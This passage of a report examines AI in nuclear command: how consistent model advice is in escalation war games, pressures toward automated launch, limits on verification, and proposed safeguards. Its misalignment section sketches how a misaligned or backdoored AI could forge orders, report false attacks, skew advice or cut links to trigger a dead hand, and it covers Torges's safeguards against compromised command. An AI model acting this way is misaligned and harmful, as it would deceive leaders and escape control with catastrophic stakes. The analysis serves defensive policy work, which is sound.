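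The studies are better evidence about how stable such advice is. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options had changed. Models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

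Payne's finding about deadlines is the most relevant to nuclear command, because a missile warning always comes with a deadline. A model that seemed restrained in months of unhurried testing might behave quite differently if told that the first warheads would land in nine minutes. However, the finding comes from only 21 games, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

It is also hard to tell from a single answer whether an AI adviser is consistent. Jensen and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a model repeat each question and report how often the answers agree. Staff could do the same in a real crisis, since running a model five times takes little longer than running it once. If the model advised waiting three times and making a nuclear threat twice, the president would at least know that its advice was unsettled. Five identical answers would be harder to interpret,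 because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on escalation in the tests, also chose nuclear use most often.

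## What could lead a government to automate the launch decision, and what holds it back?

A government would be most tempted to automate the launch decision if it expected its leaders to die in the first minutes of a war. It might also automate the decision because it thought a rival already had, or because it distrusted its own officers. Leaders usually want to keep the decision for themselves, they fear a mistaken launch, and many have weapons that can survive an attack and be launched later. As far as outsiders can tell, these restraints have kept governments from automating the decision, but some of them depend on calm conditions.

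### Reasons to automate

Fear of decapitation is strongest in a state with few weapons or one indispensable leader. If a country has a dozen missiles and only one man can order their launch, an attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying the missiles or killing him. North Korea is the obvious example, and its law already requires an "automatic" strike if its command system is in danger. The United States has less reason to worry because it has missile submarines and a line of successors to the president.

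AI may add to the fear. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers whether a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, could get past an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems. A state that thought a rival was close to having such an AI might want a launch system that worked without its usual command links. But an automatic trigger also relies on computers and sensors, so the same AI might disable it or set it off. A very simple device, cut off from other networks, would be harder to hack but worse at judging whether an attack was real.

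Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that faster conventional war could have a similar effect, because a government that feared a rapid defeat would also fear for its command posts. They also describe a motive unrelated to retaliation. A country losing a conventional war might automate its nuclear threats to make its enemies back down. In their British experiments, members of Parliament were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, even though they did not, on average, find it more believable. But a convincing bluff is nearly as useful for coercion as a real system and much safer, so a government seeking coercion has more reason to announce an automatic system than to build one.

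Believing that a rival has automated its launch decision is a poor strategic reason to do the same. A rival's dead hand makes that rival riskier to attack, but it doesn't make a government's own leaders or weapons easier to destroy. The rival's system might launch by mistake, but a second automated system would not prevent that. But governments do not always reason this way. AI Frontiers cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Lowther and McGiffin cited Perimeter as a precedent, and future advocates could cite the bunker in the Urals as a newer one, although the evidence for its automatic mode comes from one retired general. If states also have a reason to bluff about such systems, a government could copy one that does not exist.

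A leader may also distrust the officers who would have to act. Those with predelegated authority could launch without good reason, and those who hold the last key in a bunker could refuse to turn it. A machine that worked as intended would do neither, which might appeal to a ruler who fears a coup. But he would depend on the engineers who wrote and maintained the software, and he would find them hard to supervise if he could not read the code.

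All these pressures are more dangerous when an automatic mode is already built but switched off, because a leader can then give in to them within minutes. Perimeter would act only while it was switched on, according to War on the Rocks, and Lowther and McGiffin's design has a similar switch. Generals can approve such a mode in peacetime without ever expecting to use it, which leaves a leader in a crisis to decide only whether to turn it on.

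Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a war game in which the players learn that an enemy cyberweapon can penetrate the links between the president and the nuclear forces, so any launch order might fail to arrive. Some players gave officers at the missile sites authority to launch. Others wanted to automate the launch completely, which happened with "surprising regularity" and unsettled the Stanford researcher Jacquelyn Schneider more. The players were not real leaders, and the scenario was built around the failure that a dead hand is meant to overcome. Still, the game suggests that people can quickly come to want an automatic launch once they think their orders will not get through.

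### Reasons to hold back

An AI Frontiers article predicts that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, largely because political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. Elected leaders would also face a public outcry. The article reports that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". It argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up control. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch.

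This is a strong argument against a machine that could overrule a living leader, but a weaker one against a machine that carries out a leader's instructions after his death, which he might see as a way to keep control of the decision. Eisenhower and Johnson both wanted to make the decision themselves, but they approved instructions in advance in case they could not.

By most accounts, the Soviet military rejected a fully automatic system because it feared accidents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* similarly calls using AI to automate retaliatory launch "highly risky". Leaders also have a selfish reason to avoid automation, since retaliation for a mistaken launch would probably kill them.

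A country with submarines at sea and missiles on trucks has less need to launch quickly, because an enemy would struggle to destroy them all at once. Their crews still need an order to launch, so the country also has to protect its leaders and radio links.

AI might make those weapons easier to find. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, worries about AI that continuously tracks nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). A paper on international security from OpenAI warns that nobody is prepared for "a century of military science occurring every decade", and that stability depends on submarines staying hidden. Herbert Lin also worries about submarines in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), but points out that AI cannot escape the laws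 of physics or create new facts from nothing. Better software can't find a submarine that no sensor has picked up, so the danger also depends on progress in sensors.

The armed forces have little professional interest in automating a launch. According to AI Frontiers, they want AI in combat to find and hit moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are large and usually chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence about China, which would be unlikely to publicize such a project. But it fits the American record, where even General Shanahan, an enthusiast for military AI, immediately rejected a dead hand.

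A government that automated its launch decision would also damage its reputation, especially if it had promised to keep humans in control. To deter states further, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest threatening economic sanctions against any state caught developing such a system. The reputational damage and the sanctions would both depend on others finding out about the system.

### Which restraints would survive a crisis?

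The physical restraints are the most likely to last through a crisis. A submarine that was safe at sea beforehand is probably still safe when the crisis begins, whatever the president's state of mind. If nobody has already built an automatic mode, engineers would struggle to design, test and install a reliable launch trigger within a few days, though a desperate government might try a crude one.

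A leader's wish to keep the decision is much less dependable, because it lasts only while the leader expects to stay alive and in contact. Fear of accidents could grow or weaken in a crisis. False alarms are probably more common then, which is a reason for more caution, but a leader who is convinced that an attack is coming may see a mistaken launch as the smaller danger. Time to reconsider would help, but a mode that a leader can switch on at once doesn't provide it. AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first frantic days, and that Kennedy's government later dropped them.

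Military caution works mainly by slowing decisions about what to build, so it would matter less once a president could turn on the automatic mode alone. Reputation is probably the weakest restraint, because a government that expects imminent destruction will not worry much about contradicting a statement it published in Lima. The important choices are therefore made in peacetime, when a government decides whether to build the mode, how many people must agree to activate it, and whether its forces can safely wait to launch.

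### Why nobody can check the promise

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that other countries could see. Satellites could watch a country build silos or submarines, and inspectors could count missiles. Inspectors would have nothing similar to count when checking for human control. If Khalin's account is right, Russia's two modes may differ only by a software setting. An inspector could find officers at their posts in the bunker and still not know which mode the system would be in later that day.

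Lin calls any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". Inspectors would have to see the code that is actually running, and a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Even an honest government would have good reason to refuse inspection, because an enemy might learn from the code how to trigger or disable the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* likewise warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's weapons.

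Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes what serious verification would involve. Countries would agree on how much to share of their models' weights (the numbers that a trained AI system runs on), code, training data and logs, with protection for secrets. They would also monitor the computing power each of them used to develop military AI, much as inspectors now monitor nuclear material. This monitoring might reveal that a country was training a large model for its forces, but it wouldn't detect a trigger that checks three or four fixed conditions, because that kind of trigger needs no training and could run on almost any computer.

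Spies and careless officials may reveal more than inspectors could. Schwartz and Horowitz mention human sources and intercepted messages, and outsiders learned of Russia's automatic mode from a newspaper for veterans. So a government that cheats runs some risk of exposure. But a lack of leaks cannot prove that no automatic mode exists, which is what a rival would most like to know.

### What could the proposed remedies show?

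Agreed definitions would be the easiest remedy. Kimball (2026) complains in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the "human in the loop" principle has no agreed definitions, rules or means of accountability. In his earlier speech, he quotes two reports to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that describe the human role differently. The United States said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia said human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, and that technological progress would not change this.

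Russia's statement comes closer to promising human control than anything in its doctrine, but it leaves the same loophole, because a leader could approve a launch in advance by turning on an automatic mode. A definition of human control that excluded advance approval would close that loophole. It would show what each government was willing to say in public, but it would not show how its equipment works.

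Rivals could learn a little more by discussing their procedures. Kimball wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in their command systems and what they do about the risks. Officers could explain, for example, how many people have to confirm a warning without revealing where those people work. Rivals could check the answers against their own intelligence for contradictions. A well-prepared liar might still go undetected, but the officers would at least know each other if they later had to discuss a false alarm.

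A government can carry out a nuclear fail-safe review without a rival's cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check on how well a country's nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind past reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Good reviewers may also be hard to find, because the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers do not understand advanced AI. Through a review, a government could discover that a supposedly harmless program was influencing a warning display. Other countries would learn only that a review had taken place, unless the government shared some of the findings.

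A rule against acting on warnings that come only from AI would address a danger that the Lima statement does not. It would require at least one piece of evidence that had not passed through AI, such as a direct radar feed, before anyone could order a launch. Presenters at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) were similarly more concerned about AI outputs that nobody could check and that were meant for rapid decisions than about outputs that people could check without time pressure.

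Lin supports such a bar with the false attack warning of November 1979. He argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the attack for a real one, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report. That is true only if the AI lacked access to the direct sensor feeds, which officers used to catch the mistake. But the case still supports the bar, because the bar would keep at least one such feed outside the AI.

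The rule would slow the launch decision, at least for a state that relies on launch on warning. A state that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating could follow it easily, because it would not need AI to confirm that a city had been destroyed. Other countries could not verify that a state was following the rule, although they might see signs of it in exercises. Kimball proposes a related hardware barrier that would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. An inspector could confirm the absence of a cable more easily than the absence of code, but a president could still believe the disconnected system's warnings.

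War on the Rocks has published a proposal for an agreed numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. A limit would give designers a target, but serious false alarms are too rare for any country to prove that it had met the target.

Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding treaty that each member would also write into its domestic law. They accept that verification might be impossible, but a domestic law would give engineers and officials grounds to refuse to build an automatic system, or to report one, in countries where they could safely do so.

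Other measures reduce the temptation to automate, and a state would gain from them even if its rivals were cheating. It could protect its command posts or put more of its weapons where an enemy cannot find them. Lin notes that getting rid of missiles in silos would remove the need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether to do it.

### What if the AI were misaligned?

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its operators did not intend. Withholding launch authority from such a system would give real protection, because software without launch codes or a connection to the missiles cannot fire them. But the system could still affect what leaders believe and whether their messages get through.

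| What the AI might do | Does withholding launch authority prevent it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Send a launch order | Yes, unless it can steal or forge the codes | Separate networks and strong authentication |
| Report an attack that is not happening | No | Sensor feeds that bypass the AI |
| Skew the advice a leader receives | No | Advisers with their own information |
| Block or delay messages | No | Backup links that the AI cannot reach |

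Skewed advice would probably be the hardest to detect. A summary could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one radar that had detected nothing. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing and interpreting large amounts of data. In that statement, quoted by Kimball, the commander did not say that AI advises on launches, but such analysis can influence the people who do.

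Interference with communications would be especially dangerous in a country with a dead hand. Silence from the leadership is one of Perimeter's conditions for a launch, so an AI could meet that condition by cutting the lines, without tampering with the missiles. The sensors would still have to register nuclear explosions, which is a good reason to insist on that second condition. Scharre and Depp mention the Pentagon's work on AI to defend command networks, which carries a related risk because such software may need wide access that a misaligned system could abuse.

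There is no public evidence that any military AI has secretly pursued aims of its own, and such misalignment might be hard to tell from sabotage. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how an enemy could corrupt a system's training data, feed it false sensor readings, or plant a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A system with such a behaviour could pass every test and then fail in a war.

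AI can be dangerous without hostile aims. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could start one by amplifying leaders' blind spots, flooding them with information and speeding up escalation. Independent sensors and advisers would help against all these problems, so a government doesn't have to settle how likely misalignment is before paying for them.

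### The safeguard that leaders resist

Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Stefan Torges (2026) asks in *Single points of failure in military AI command* what the rest of the armed forces could learn from nuclear command. Soldiers in an ordinary army mostly obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. This makes it hard for one corrupt commander to misuse the whole force.

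Torges fears that armies will lose this protection as they replace people with machines that obey perfectly. Some air forces are already developing drones that take orders from a single crewed aircraft. In the extreme case, one person would command a fully automated force, and anyone who took over that position would control all of it. Torges considers three threats: an outside hacker, an insider staging a coup, and misaligned AI systems.

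Nuclear states have faced a similar problem for decades, because a handful of people control enormous force. Torges sorts their safeguards into three kinds:

- **Integrity of command** ensures that forces act only on genuine orders, through authentication codes and well-protected communications.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one compromised part can reach, and avoids a weakness that all the parts share.
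- **Soundness of command** checks the order itself, by requiring more than one party to approve it or by allowing people lower down to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Leaders have good reason to support integrity and containment, because both protect their control from hackers and rebels. Soundness of command limits what leaders themselves can do, and they usually have to agree to it. The United States, for example, spends heavily on codes and protected links, but the president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent. Leaders do sometimes accept such a limit, as in the Soviet Union, where the defence minister had to join the leader in ordering a first strike.

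Torges's distinctions also show why a misaligned AI adviser would be hard to guard against. Authentication stops forged orders, and containment limits the damage if an AI takes over part of the network. But if false information from the adviser persuades the president to attack, the order is genuine and the whole force is supposed to obey it. Only soundness of command could stop that order, and a second official who had read the same AI summary might agree with the president.

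Leaders can also object that requiring a second approval would cause delay and make it easier for an enemy to prevent a launch by killing the leadership. This objection has some merit for retaliation but much less for a first strike, when the leader chooses the moment. The requirement may also be hard to apply to conventional forces, because two people can review a nuclear decision that might come once in a lifetime but not each of the thousands of choices a drone force could make in a day.

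### Does nuclear restraint predict restraint elsewhere?

Some signs suggest that restraint over nuclear launch could spread to other military operations. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi extended the idea of human involvement to all major military operations. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June required military AI to be reliable and controllable, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command.

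The same memorandum ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster, which suggests, like most of the other evidence, that nuclear launch is a special case. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They question whether the Pentagon can evaluate such systems before deploying them. In the autumn, according to Keating, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI.

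Mistakes have not reversed this trend. Keating writes that outdated data in Maven probably led to the bombing of a school in Minab on the first day of the war. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded with upgrades meant to make the system recheck its intelligence before recommending a target. Kimball writes that the major military powers have generally resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons and military AI.

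Governments have understandable reasons for treating nuclear launch differently from conventional targeting. A state with submarines gains little from automating nuclear launch, and a single mistake could destroy the country. Automating conventional targeting saves staff and time every day, and a government usually survives a mistake. Torges also expects competition to make restraint harder, since a military may feel forced to automate once its adversary has done so. Restraint over nuclear launch is therefore a poor guide to what governments will do where automation is more useful.

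Automation in conventional war could also undermine restraint over nuclear weapons. Lin imagines an AI authorized to carry out non-nuclear attacks on satellites that help aim conventional weapons. If those satellites also supported nuclear forces, the country losing them might think a nuclear attack was coming. Its leaders would still decide whether to launch, but with less information and a greater fear of a decapitation strike.
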